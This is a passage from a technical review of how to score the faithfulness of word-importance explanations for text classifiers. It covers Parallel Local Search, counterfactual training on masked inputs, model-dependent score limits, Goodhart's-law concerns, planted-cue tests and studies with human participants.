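| MultiRC | −5.20 / −5.90 | −7.42 / −5.97 | −10.17 / −9.77 | 39.75 / 28.57 | 35.29 / 22.19 | 39.95 / 26.96 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.07 / −14.92 | −17.05 / −12.69 | −20.76 / −20.33 | 47.60 / 33.97 | 42.81 / 26.48 | 56.31 / 38.71 |

PLS was the only method that consistently beat random search. Its largest leads were 7.6 points of Sufficiency on Evidence Inference with Counterfactual-Trained models and 17 points of Comprehensiveness on BoolQ with Standard models. On the two datasets with short texts, the lead never exceeded about 1.6 points, and on SST-2 it was close to zero.

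PLS also beat LIME everywhere except in Comprehensiveness on MultiRC with Counterfactual-Trained models. Its largest lead in Comprehensiveness was 20.8 points. The paper's text gives 12.9 points as the largest lead in Sufficiency, but that figure is for Counterfactual-Trained models on SNLI. The table shows a lead of almost 22 points for Standard models on the same dataset.

### How good random search turned out to be

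Hase and colleagues report SST-2 separately. On the other five datasets, with two kinds of model each, random search beat LIME on Sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Integrated Gradients, Anchors, Gradient Search and Taylor Search did worse than LIME. Counting both scores, these four methods beat random search in only one of 80 comparisons, when Taylor Search led by 0.22 points on Evidence Inference.

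Random search has the advantage of scoring every subset it tries with the metric used in the final evaluation. LIME and Integrated Gradients never do this. Gradient Search does it every 20 steps but still lost every time, which suggests that gradients poorly predict the effect of adding or removing a whole word.

LIME did much better on Comprehensiveness, where it beat random search on three of the five datasets with Standard models and on four of the five with Counterfactual-Trained ones. The likely reason is that random search is much less likely to find a good explanation by chance for Comprehensiveness than for Sufficiency. Suppose a text has 100 words, and any one of five words is enough to support the prediction. A random set of ten words contains at least one of the five about 42% of the time, so random search will find a good explanation for Sufficiency almost at once. For Comprehensiveness,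 it has to remove all five together, and a random set of ten contains all five only about once in 300,000 draws. LIME doesn't have to find all five in a single draw, because it gives each word its own weight.

Ordered Search, which uses LIME to decide which subsets to check, had lower Comprehensiveness than plain LIME on all four datasets with long documents, for both kinds of model. Because these documents contain so many words, using the budget to estimate LIME's weights accurately apparently worked better than using it to check variations of a rough estimate.

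### Short texts and small budgets

On SST-2, the explanations could be compared with the best possible ones, found by exhaustive search. According to the supplement, PLS matched the optimal Sufficiency for both kinds of model and came within 0.01 points of the optimal Comprehensiveness. LIME fell short of the optimum by 2.9 to 3.9 points.

That result doesn't apply to long documents. The texts were so short that PLS was nearly an exhaustive search, and even random search came within 0.3 points of the optimum. On FEVER's longer documents, the supplement's curves show PLS still improving when the search budget ran out, while random search and Ordered Search had levelled off. The PLS scores for long documents are therefore probably some way from the best possible.

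In the main comparison, search methods also had four times LIME's total budget. When Hase and colleagues cut the search budget to 250 passes per sparsity, search methods were significantly better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in 8. LIME had the best Comprehensiveness in 7 of the 12 cases, all on long documents. On Evidence Inference with Standard models, for example, LIME scored 47.61 and PLS scored 41.90.

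With this smaller budget, PLS had lower Comprehensiveness than random search on FEVER and MultiRC. Each of its ten chains had only 25 passes and changed one word at a time. MultiRC documents average over 300 tokens, so a chain that started with a poor selection could not move far from it, while random search tried 250 unrelated selections. Hase and colleagues suggest LIME for people who want high Comprehensiveness at many sparsities and have little compute, and PLS for everyone else.

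Two further checks in the supplement support the ranking of the methods. With Counterfactual-Trained RoBERTa models on SNLI and FEVER, PLS did best on both scores. When Hase and colleagues computed the scores from log-odds for two of the BERT datasets, the three methods kept the same order. Both checks used only Counterfactual-Trained models, so they don't test the difference between the two kinds of training.

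### What Counterfactual Training did to the scores

Hase and colleagues say the scores are "often much worse" for Counterfactual-Trained models, which is accurate for Comprehensiveness. With PLS, Comprehensiveness was lower for these models on all six datasets, by 1.8 points on SNLI and by 7 to 25 points on the others. The largest drop was on BoolQ, from 72.78 to 47.80. More searching doesn't seem to close this gap, because the two BoolQ scores were already about 23 points apart with a quarter of the budget.

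Sufficiency, by contrast, was worse for socially aligned explanations on only two of the six tasks. It got much worse on SNLI, going from −1.65 to 14.16, and somewhat worse on SST-2, going from −0.91 to 2.68. It changed by less than half a point on MultiRC and Evidence Inference, and improved by 2.4 points on BoolQ and 1.6 points on FEVER.

The two tasks where Sufficiency got worse are the ones with short inputs and no protected query. At a sparsity of 5%, an SNLI model receives about two words of a 24-token sentence pair. Two words aren't enough to tell whether one sentence entails another, so a model that has learned to deal with missing words should lose confidence, and a bad Sufficiency is the right result. A FEVER model at the same sparsity is still given the whole claim and about 14 tokens of the document, which can be enough to classify the claim. This would explain the pattern, but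 the tasks differ in other ways, and the experiment didn't vary input length or query treatment separately.

### Why a better score is no reason to prefer a Standard model

Hase and colleagues think it would be a mistake to conclude from the scores that Standard models are easier to explain and so preferable. In their view, the scores are easier to optimise when the masked texts are OOD, because it's easier to find subsets that push the model's confidence close to 1 or 0. A Standard model's score then partly measures accidents of training.

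The BoolQ results fit this reading. The Standard models' Comprehensiveness of 72.78 means that their average confidence in the original answer fell to 27% or less without the selected words. Because BoolQ has only two answers, the typical Standard model had switched to the opposite answer rather than just become unsure. For Counterfactual-Trained models, the same calculation only shows that average confidence fell to 52% or less.

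The weaker explanation methods also suggest that Standard models react erratically to masked text. If they do, scores with these models should be more extreme in both directions, and they are. On BoolQ, the eight methods' Sufficiency ranged from −1.17 to 20.78 with Standard models and from −3.52 to 9.05 with Counterfactual-Trained ones. The range also narrowed for both scores on the other four datasets for which Hase and colleagues report all eight methods. Integrated Gradients, which had some of the worst scores, had better Sufficiency with Counterfactual-Trained models on all five datasets. Counterfactual Training therefore mainly hurt methods that were good at finding extremes.

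Comprehensiveness can also fall for a reason unrelated to OOD inputs. If a model has learned through Counterfactual Training to use "wonderful" as well as "loved", it has more evidence left when "loved" is removed, and its lower score is correct. Hase and colleagues didn't separate this effect from the erratic behaviour of Standard models.

The Standard model's good scores are worthless if they come from erratic behaviour, but if the model relies on fewer words, they reflect a real property that some people might want because it makes a short explanation more complete. In either case, the scores don't show that explanations of the Standard model are more faithful. But the supplement's claim that social alignment is the "only reason" for choosing between the two kinds of model is slightly too strong, because a small loss of accuracy on complete texts and the number of words a model relies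 on are also reasons.

### Confidence on the complete text

Both scores are measured relative to the model's confidence on the complete input, which may differ between the two kinds of model. Suppose a Standard model gives the film review a 0.98 probability of being positive, and a Counterfactual-Trained model gives it 0.90. Both return 0.95 with only the best words visible and 0.40 with the most important words removed.

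| | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Counterfactual-Trained | −0.05 | 0.50 |

The Counterfactual-Trained model has better Sufficiency and worse Comprehensiveness, although the two models treat the masked texts identically. The same changes occur on BoolQ and FEVER.

More generally, if the confidence on the complete text is $c$, both scores must lie between $c - 1$ and $c$. This is why Evidence Inference has such strongly negative values. A Sufficiency of −20.76 is possible only if the average confidence on complete texts is below 80%, so a selection of words can raise it a lot.

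The published scores are enough to check whether this shift accounts for the whole trade-off. Let $e_S$ be the explanation that PLS finds for Sufficiency and $e_C$ the one it finds for Comprehensiveness. Subtracting one score from the other removes the complete text from the calculation:

$$\text{Comp} - \text{Suff} = f(\text{Replace}(x, e_S))_{\hat y} - f(\text{Replace}(x, e_C))_{\hat y}.$$

What remains is the distance between the highest and the lowest confidence that PLS could produce by hiding words. Applied to the averages in the first table, it gives:

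| Dataset | Standard | Counterfactual-Trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.60 | 72.02 | −17.58 |
| SST-2 | 57.19 | 46.57 | −10.62 |
| BoolQ | 73.95 | 51.32 | −22.63 |
| FEVER | 39.76 | 27.73 | −12.03 |
| MultiRC | 50.12 | 36.73 | −13.39 |
| Evidence Inference | 77.07 | 59.04 | −18.03 |

The distance shrinks on every dataset, by 11 to 23 points. A difference in confidence on complete texts can therefore explain some of the change in each score, but not the overall pattern. Counterfactual-Trained models do respond less strongly to the removal of words. Hase and colleagues' reading predicts this, but so does the innocent explanation that these models have more words to rely on when some are removed.

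### Scores that depend on the model

There is a broader objection to comparing these scores between models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the best and worst attainable values differ from model to model, even when the explanation is perfect. They give the example of two linear models with four features, each of which is either 0 or 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4 .$$

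When all the features are 1, both models return 1, and the true importance of each feature is its coefficient. Edin and colleagues remove the features one at a time in order of importance and average the falls in output. For $f_1$ the falls are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so its Comprehensiveness is 0.75. For $f_2$ it is 0.90. Sufficiency is also better for $f_2$, at 0.35 compared with 0.50. The explanations are equally correct, and $f_2$ scores better only because it depends mostly on one feature.

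The highest attainable score can differ widely between real models. Edin and colleagues used exhaustive search on short Yelp reviews and found that it was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. They list the paper by Hase and colleagues among eleven studies whose comparisons between models may be misleading.

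Their remedy is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest attainable}}{\text{highest attainable} - \text{lowest attainable}} .$$

For long texts they estimate the limits with Zhou and Shah's beam search. Rescaling often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the order of explanation methods within a model, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. Hase and colleagues compared PLS with random search within models, so this objection hardly affects their finding that PLS is better, but their comparison between Standard and Counterfactual-Trained models needs care.

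But rescaling wouldn't be very informative for PLS, because PLS is itself a search for the limits. On SST-2 it reached them almost exactly. The optimal Sufficiency was −0.91 for Standard models and 2.68 for Counterfactual-Trained models, so no explanation of the same length could have avoided the extra 3.6 points. LIME was about equally far from the optimum for both (2.9 and 3.2 points). On this dataset, then, Counterfactual Training changed the best achievable score but hardly made the best explanation harder to approximate.

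Edin and colleagues ran their experiments on publicly available, fine-tuned models and replaced words with MASK tokens. They did not try to bring the masked texts into distribution, so some of the variation they found between models may come from the models responding erratically to masked text.

### Beam search on a model trained with masking

Madsen and colleagues ran Zhou and Shah's beam search, with a beam width of ten, on models that had gone through masked fine-tuning. They used it to find the masking order that would lower the model's confidence fastest. For comparison, they used leave-one-out and several gradient-based methods, recomputing these importances as the masking went on.

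Their faithfulness score compares the accuracy of the model under this masking with its accuracy under random masking. It is the average difference over all masking rates from 0 to 100%, so higher is better and a random explanation scores zero. The results for RoBERTa-base on SST-2 and on bAbI-2, a set of synthetic question-answering puzzles, were:

| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |
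| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, ignoring signs | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, ignoring signs | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Size of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |

Beam search performed best on both datasets, but on bAbI-2 its lead was within the margin of error. Keeping track of signs improved results far more than searching did. A method that ignores signs treats a word that counts against the prediction as if it supported it. On SST-2, ignoring signs made leave-one-out 35 points worse, while beam search was less than 5 points better than signed leave-one-out.

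Beam search's small lead isn't surprising, since leave-one-out with repeated recomputation is already a kind of greedy search. Leave-one-out beat beam search on BoolQ, by 26.3 to 21.2, and slightly on two other datasets. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the limited width of the beam. Another possible reason is that beam search minimises confidence while the faithfulness score measures accuracy, and the two don't always fall together. Beam search also becomes slow on longer texts, because the number of passes grows with the square of the length. Madsen and colleagues couldn't run it on their four datasets with the longest texts.

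The SST-2 score of 56.4 corresponds to an average accuracy of roughly 25%, whereas always guessing the more common class would give 51%. Beam search hid evidence for the right answer and left evidence for the wrong one visible, and the model relied on it. These models had trained on masked texts, and a statistical test had found little sign that the texts were OOD. So search can also drive confidence to extremes on in-distribution inputs, and an extreme score doesn't by itself show that a model is behaving erratically.

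These results don't measure the downside of masked fine-tuning, because Madsen and colleagues deliberately left out a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. They argue that the faithfulness score would be invalid for a model that wasn't trained on masked texts. They did compare their models with an earlier benchmark that retrains the model after each round of masking. Gradients scored higher on the new models, which agrees with the improvement that Hase and colleagues found for the Sufficiency of Integrated Gradients. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is imperfect, because retraining can leak the correct label into the pattern of masked words.

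### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between Standard and Counterfactual-Trained models on a large, recent language model, but the two scores are still in use. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how pruning a language model's attention layers affects explanations, applies both scores to LIME and SHAP. The warning from Edin and colleagues about comparing models also applies to comparing a model with its pruned version.

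The most ambitious attempt to bring masked inputs into distribution does the masking during pretraining instead of fine-tuning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters. The model learns to write by restoring masked tokens, and the share of masked tokens varies from none to all, so it learns to treat a MASK token as missing information without an extra training step. The team explains the model's outputs using Integrated Gradients, with the MASK embedding as the baseline.

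They describe the path from that baseline to the real input as made up of states the model was trained on. Strictly, this is true only of the two ends. The model was trained on MASK tokens and words, but Integrated Gradients also evaluates it on blends of the two.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. That gap reflects the whole design, including a component that routes predictions through human-readable concepts, so it doesn't show how much masking alone lowers performance. The paper's interpretability metrics concern those concepts and don't measure the sufficiency or comprehensiveness of explanations of the input.

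## Whether a better score means a better explanation

Researchers usually design an explanation method around some idea of importance, such as LIME's linear weights, and then score it with metrics like Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness. Zhou and Shah ask why researchers don't optimize the score directly. If the score measures the quality of an explanation, researchers could define the best explanation as the one with the best score and search for it.

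Occlusion already does this for two less common metrics. One counts how often removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. The other compares the ranking of the words with how far the prediction falls when each word is removed on its own. Occlusion ranks words by that fall, so no method can beat it on either metric. This could mean that occlusion is the best method, or that metrics which never remove two words together are too narrow.

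The general worry is that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it (Goodhart's law). A search could exploit the details of a metric, or odd behaviour in the model, and find explanations that score well but are good in no other respect.

### Testing the explanations that search finds

To test this, Zhou and Shah ran their beam search on a RoBERTa classifier and short film-review sentences. The search maximised Comprehensiveness minus Sufficiency. They then scored the resulting explanations on four metrics that the search had not optimised (the last four columns below).

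| Method | Comp. (higher is better) | Suff. (lower) | Class changes without the top word (higher) | Words removed before the class changes (lower) | Rank correlation, single removals (higher) | Rank correlation, words restored in order (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
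| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Beam search won on the two metrics it optimised and on one of the other four. It came third on the two metrics where occlusion can't lose, just behind LIME on one and well behind it on the other. A random ranking won on the remaining metric, but this reflects how the metric works more than how good the methods are. The metric starts from an empty text and restores words from the bottom of the ranking up. A good ranking puts words that count against the prediction at the bottom, so confidence first falls and then rises, and the metric penalises the fall.

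They also added random noise to the rankings, with a standard deviation of up to four places. If beam search had relied on unusual combinations of words, even a little noise should have sharply lowered its scores. Its Comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of the other methods but was still the highest at the strongest noise. They then compared each method's importances with human ratings of how positive or negative each word is. Beam search agreed with the ratings better than every method except LIME. They conclude that there is at most slight overfitting.

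These tests are narrowly reassuring about Goodhart's law. But all six metrics delete words and run the same classifier on what is left, and Zhou and Shah set aside the question of whether that takes the text out of distribution. If a classifier reacts wrongly to fragments in general, a search can score better on several of these metrics at once because of it, and the improvement would persist under some shuffling.

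The metrics can also conflict. In the earlier example "Fine, not bad", the best single word to keep is "fine", with a Sufficiency of 0.30. But removing it raises the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.95, so its Comprehensiveness is −0.05, the worst of the three words. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals are possible between any two of Sufficiency, Comprehensiveness and infidelity, which measures how badly the importances predict the effect of altering the input.

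In their view, this is because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Anyone who scores faithfulness has to decide what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons would test that claim, and how to combine the results. They argue that the setting has to justify these decisions. For example, US lenders must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons. The procedure ranks fixed-length lists of features by the average Shapley-type contribution of the features in each list. The legal setting supported some of the procedure's choices and left others open.

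### A model that counts every digit

In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) argue that searching for inputs that can be dropped without changing the prediction suffers from hindsight bias. The search may show that a word was unnecessary, but that information wasn't available to the model when it processed the text.

Their example is a model that takes a sequence of digits and outputs whether it contains more 8s than 1s. A search for a small sufficient subset returns a single 8, because one 8 alone has more 8s than 1s. Yet they found evidence that the trained model counts all the 8s and 1s before producing its output.

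To see how this affects the scores, take the sequence 8, 1, 3, 8, 1, 8, and suppose that the model's log-odds for "more 8s" equal the number of 8s minus the number of 1s. (This rule is invented.)

| Digits kept | Log-odds | P("more 8s") | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| One 8 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Three 8s | 3 | 0.95 | −0.22 |
| One 8 and both 1s | −1 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

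A single 8 reproduces the model's output exactly, and the three 8s together get the best score. The 1s appear in neither explanation, although each 1 moved the log-odds as much as each 8 did. Explanations chosen for comprehensiveness also leave out the 1s, because removing a 1 makes the model more confident.

Hase and colleagues reply in their supplement that if someone dislikes the best solution to an optimisation problem, the objective must have left out something they care about, and the search method isn't the problem. De Cao and colleagues want the explanation to identify every token that the model used, but the objective they criticise only requires the prediction to stay the same. Given a formal definition of "used by the model", a search could look for explanations that meet it.

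The supplement doesn't offer a definition. One candidate is to require that the left-out tokens make no difference in any combination. Let $\ell$ be the log-odds of the original prediction and let $s \ge e$ mean that $s$ keeps everything $e$ keeps, and possibly more. The objective is then

$$\min_e \sum_i e_i \quad\text{such that}\quad \big|\ell(x) - \ell(\text{Replace}(x,s))\big| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } s \ge e .$$

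With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a single 8 fails because putting back one of the hidden 1s changes the log-odds from 1 to 0. The three 8s together also fail. The only solution is all three 8s and both 1s, without the irrelevant 3.

This objective also has drawbacks. The number of combinations to check doubles with each additional token left out. In ordinary text, where most words have some small effect, a strict $\varepsilon$ would make the explanation almost as long as the input. The objective also depends only on the model's output, so it can miss part of what the model did. If the model counted every digit but always gave the winner a probability of 0.99, the objective would return only the three 8s, and a researcher would have to look inside the network to find out that the 1s mattered.

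The reply is therefore right about search, but it concedes the point about Sufficiency, which also affects Parallel Local Search. Whether the single 8 is a bad explanation depends on what readers take it to mean. It supports one of the claims that Jacovi and Goldberg list, "this is enough to reach the decision", but not another, "this is everything that informed the decision".

The reply also leaves out a statistical side of the objection. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) describes hindsight bias as a form of overfitting. It occurs because the search starts afresh for each example and can use any smaller subset that happens to give a similar prediction. The paper proposes training one masking function on a whole dataset. This function selects what to drop from the network's internal representations without access to the final prediction.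 Hase and colleagues had poor results when they trained a single network to produce explanations, but if they judged it by Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness, those results don't settle the matter, because those are the scores in dispute.

#### Many answers with the same score

In the digit example, any of the three 8s would be an equally good one-digit explanation, and the search returns one of them by chance. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a similar example with words, where both "Tastes, good" and "Tastes, refreshing" are enough for a model's prediction and neither can be shortened. Many methods return only one such subset. A method that looks for several subsets with no words in common would still miss one of these, because both contain "Tastes". Some subsets may also be sufficient only because removing words produces an artefact. In another example from the paper, "amazing"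 occurs twice and either occurrence is sufficient, but the model's decision depended on only one of them.

An input can have very many equally good explanations. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that the number of minimal sufficient subsets for one input can grow exponentially, even for shallow decision trees, which are among the easiest models to interpret. It concludes that a single subset is not informative enough.

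When explanations tie, their scores can't be used to choose among them, and a reader who sees only one may think that the words it leaves out didn't matter. Parallel Local Search could reduce this problem without extra computation, since its ten chains can end at ten different explanations. If several of them score almost equally well, presenting them all would show readers how arbitrary the choice is.

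### Higher scores for the same explanations

A high score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised the scores of text classifiers without changing the predictions or explanations for ordinary test texts. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention weights on film reviews, and from 0.03 to 0.73 for Integrated Gradients on BoolQ.

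The average of Comprehensiveness minus Sufficiency, which can't exceed 1, rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on the film reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on BoolQ. Even randomly highlighted words reached a Comprehensiveness of 0.65 on the film reviews, higher than the 0.38 that LIME, the best of the real methods, had scored before the change.

This is possible because masked texts are recognisably different from natural documents, so a model can behave one way on complete texts and in an unrelated way on fragments. Other researchers had already shown that explanations themselves can mislead for the same reason.

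The finding matters even when nobody is trying to raise a score. Two models that agree on every complete text can still have scores that differ by almost any amount. This adds to the reason Edin and colleagues gave for being careful when comparing scores between models.

Hsia and colleagues also obtained high scores from EVAL-X, the separate evaluator that Jethani and colleagues train on randomly masked inputs. The explanations in this test contained no information about how the classifier had reached its predictions. With ten words per explanation, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on complete texts. This gap is smaller than the 10% drop that Hsia and colleagues set as the threshold, above which the gap is meant to indicate an uninformative explanation.

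Training on masked inputs clearly didn't prevent this, but the cause is probably different, since EVAL-X never examines the classifier itself.

#### Does training on masked inputs answer the criticism?

Hase and colleagues think people should be comfortable optimising Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness once a model has gone through Counterfactual Training. Hsia and colleagues are less confident about remedies for the out-of-distribution problem in general. They say that no one has yet made a positive argument that the repaired metrics are useful, and that fixing the distribution may not fix the underlying problem.

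Masked training works well against accidental high scores because it teaches the model how confident to be about a randomly masked text. But it offers little protection against deliberate ones, since whoever trains the model also decides whether to do the masked training properly. Masked texts also remain recognisable after this training.

An outsider can check part of this by masking new texts at random and comparing the model's confidence with how often it is right. A model that is nearly certain about almost empty texts would fail this check. But the check doesn't cover the unusual masks that a search selects.

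Masked training doesn't resolve the objection of De Cao and colleagues either. Even if the digit-counting model had trained on incomplete sequences, "more 8s" could still be a sensible answer to a lone 8, and a search could still return that 8 as the explanation. Madsen and colleagues separate the two problems in their definition of faithfulness. It requires *validity*, meaning that the model has trained on the kinds of altered input used to test it, and *agreement*, meaning that the importances predict the effects of those alterations. Counterfactual Training addresses validity. Agreement depends on which alterations people test and how much error they tolerate, and the definition doesn't specify either.

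### Planting a cue in the training data

A different way to evaluate explanations is to arrange in advance what the right answer will be. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified datasets so that they knew which features a successful model had to use, and found several deficiencies in common methods. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a protocol of this kind for text classifiers:

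1. Invent a cue from tokens that don't occur in the data. It can be a single token that determines the label, a token that counts only if a second one is present, or a pair whose order determines the label.
2. Insert the cue into copies of real examples, label them accordingly, and add them to the training data, which grows by 20%.
3. Train one model on this mixture and another on the original data.
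4. Test both on new texts that all contain the cue.
5. Check whether an explanation method ranks the cue's tokens at the top.

The fourth step verifies that the model uses the cue. In their experiments, BERT models trained on the mixture were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained on the original data were right 50%, which is chance. For the two-token cues, they also put one of the tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so the model wouldn't treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

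The results depended heavily on details such as the baseline for Integrated Gradients and whether a method explained probabilities or the raw scores behind them. Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on simple cues. A method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT.

Some of Zhou and Shah's tests of beam search used planted cues. They gave each text a random label, which made its original content useless for predicting the label. They then either inserted a word or sentence that indicated the label or replaced common words according to the label (for example, turning every article into "a" for one class and "the" for the other). They altered both classes in half of these tests and only one class in the other half. The table shows the share of cue words that each method placed at the top of its ranking.

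| Method | Added word, both classes | Added word, one class | Added sentence, both classes | Added sentence, one class | Replaced words, both classes | Replaced words, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
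| Size of the gradient | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Beam search found single added words perfectly, but so did LIME and occlusion. It had a clear lead only for sentences added to one class. Zhou and Shah point out that deleting the added sentence in this case produces a typical text of the other class. In the other difficult cases, deletion produces a text that belongs to neither class. This fits Hase and colleagues' argument, because search did best where deletion produced texts like those in the training data.

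The ground truth is less certain for the longer cues. A model needs only one word of "Surely recommend it!" to recognise the class, and a method that highlights just that word is correct but gets a low score here. A perfect score may therefore be unattainable.

The main advantage of tests with planted cues over Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness is that nobody can optimise an explanation for them directly, since the explanation method isn't given the planted words. But the tests cover only the kinds of cue that someone thought to plant. They also leave the out-of-distribution question partly open, because neither Zhou and Shah nor Bastings and colleagues compared ordinary models with models trained on masked texts. Planting the same cue in both kinds of model would show whether masked training makes search better at finding it.

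In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied features extracted by a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into more interpretable parts). They used pairs of texts that differed only in a small, known change of sentiment. Attribution methods detected added sentiment with an AUROC of 0.792, but removed sentiment with an AUROC of 0.520, hardly better than chance. Zhou and Shah describe the same limit for explanations that highlight words in the text, which can't show that the model chose a class because some other word was absent.

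*Hide and Seek* (2026) adds coloured blocks to a growing share of the training images, from none to all. As the blocks predict the class more reliably, the classifier should rely less on the images' real content, and a good explanation method should assign that content less importance. This tests whether importance scores track *how much* the classifier relies on the content, although the reported correlations are based on only four shares.

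*DECAF* (You, 2026) trained classifiers to recognise shapes in scenes where the colour of the wall usually matched the shape, and measured their reliance on the wall directly by reversing the match and recording how much accuracy fell. Its explanation method reveals an image and an altered copy step by step and compares the model's outputs at each step. It sorts the differences in output into *evidence*, which points the same way as the difference for the complete images, *contradiction*, which points the opposite way, and *fragility*, which occurs when the outputs for the complete images hardly differ. Over 52 stages of training, the evidence for the wall minus the evidence for the shape correlated at 0.94 with the loss of accuracy.

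You's larger test, with 72 image classifiers, compared cases whose outputs had changed by almost the same amount. The largest of the three components matched the model's independently measured behaviour in 96.4% of cases, while the size of the change alone matched it in 35.0%, about what guessing among three equally common types would achieve. The cases were chosen to make size uninformative, so the gap would be smaller in everyday use. But Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness also measure the size of a change in output, and the result shows that this size can leave out much of the information about a model's behaviour.

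### Whether people understand the model better

Zhou and Shah argue that neither a metric nor a definition of importance can determine which explanations are best, because each can be turned into the other. For any explanation method, one can invent a metric that ranks it first by measuring how far other explanations are from that method's output. They want researchers to demonstrate a practical benefit, for example that explanations help people find more faults in a model, audit its fairness better or make better decisions. They also cite studies that cast doubt on all three of these benefits. According to Sarpong and Commey, most evaluations of attribution methods involve no people, and tests with experts doing real work remain rare, though they are often the most relevant to actual decisions.

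Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested the link between correctness and understanding directly. They showed 200 people graphs of made-up time series that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A highlighted region supposedly showed what the AI had based its decision on. Because the researchers had written the AI's rule, they could make the highlight overlap with the true region by exactly 100, 85, 70 or 55%, with a different group for each level. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without it.

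People predicted less accurately when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. Their accuracy did not fall further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than chance. Lower correctness reduced the number of people who worked out the task, instead of making everyone slightly worse.

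Correctness seems to matter, but small improvements in it may not. Nobody knows how a rise in Comprehensiveness from 0.682 to 0.740 would affect overlap with the true reasons, so we have no basis for assuming people would notice the difference between LIME and beam search.

Studies of real explanation methods have also had discouraging results. Baer and colleagues describe one in which people learned from highlighted images and then predicted a classifier's output. People's accuracy had no clear link to the methods' correctness scores, and on some datasets people were less accurate with higher-scoring methods. Another study found no relationship between such scores and how well people and an AI classified images together. These studies can't isolate the effect of correctness, because the methods' highlights also looked different and people can often recognise an image without any help.

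Tests with people are also imperfect evidence that an explanation is faithful. Some participants in Baer and colleagues' study predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. Asking people to rate their own understanding can't replace these tests, because participants' ratings matched their performance only when the highlights were fully correct.

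A faithful explanation may also be of little use because it is the wrong kind. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that faithfulness metrics for image explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations helped people, and that the explanations' complexity accounted for little of the failure. It suggests that highlights show people where to look but not what to look for. Highlights didn't help people when the important regions of two classes looked alike to them, however faithful the highlights were.

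## Explaining large language models that cannot be retrained

Most of the experiments so far used models that researchers had trained themselves and could retrain on incomplete inputs. People who want to explain a large language model's answer rarely have that option, because many of these models are available only through an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. Madsen and colleagues suspect that masked fine-tuning would work for any language model with enough capacity, but it requires access to the weights and produces a different model from the one that gave the answer.

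Large language models usually have no MASK token, because they learn to predict the next token rather than to fill in masked ones. They also output text rather than one of a few classes, so there is no obvious $f(x)_{\hat y}$ to measure. Researchers use substitutes, such as the probability of the model's original response, or the share of new responses that match it. Only the second works when the interface returns no probabilities.

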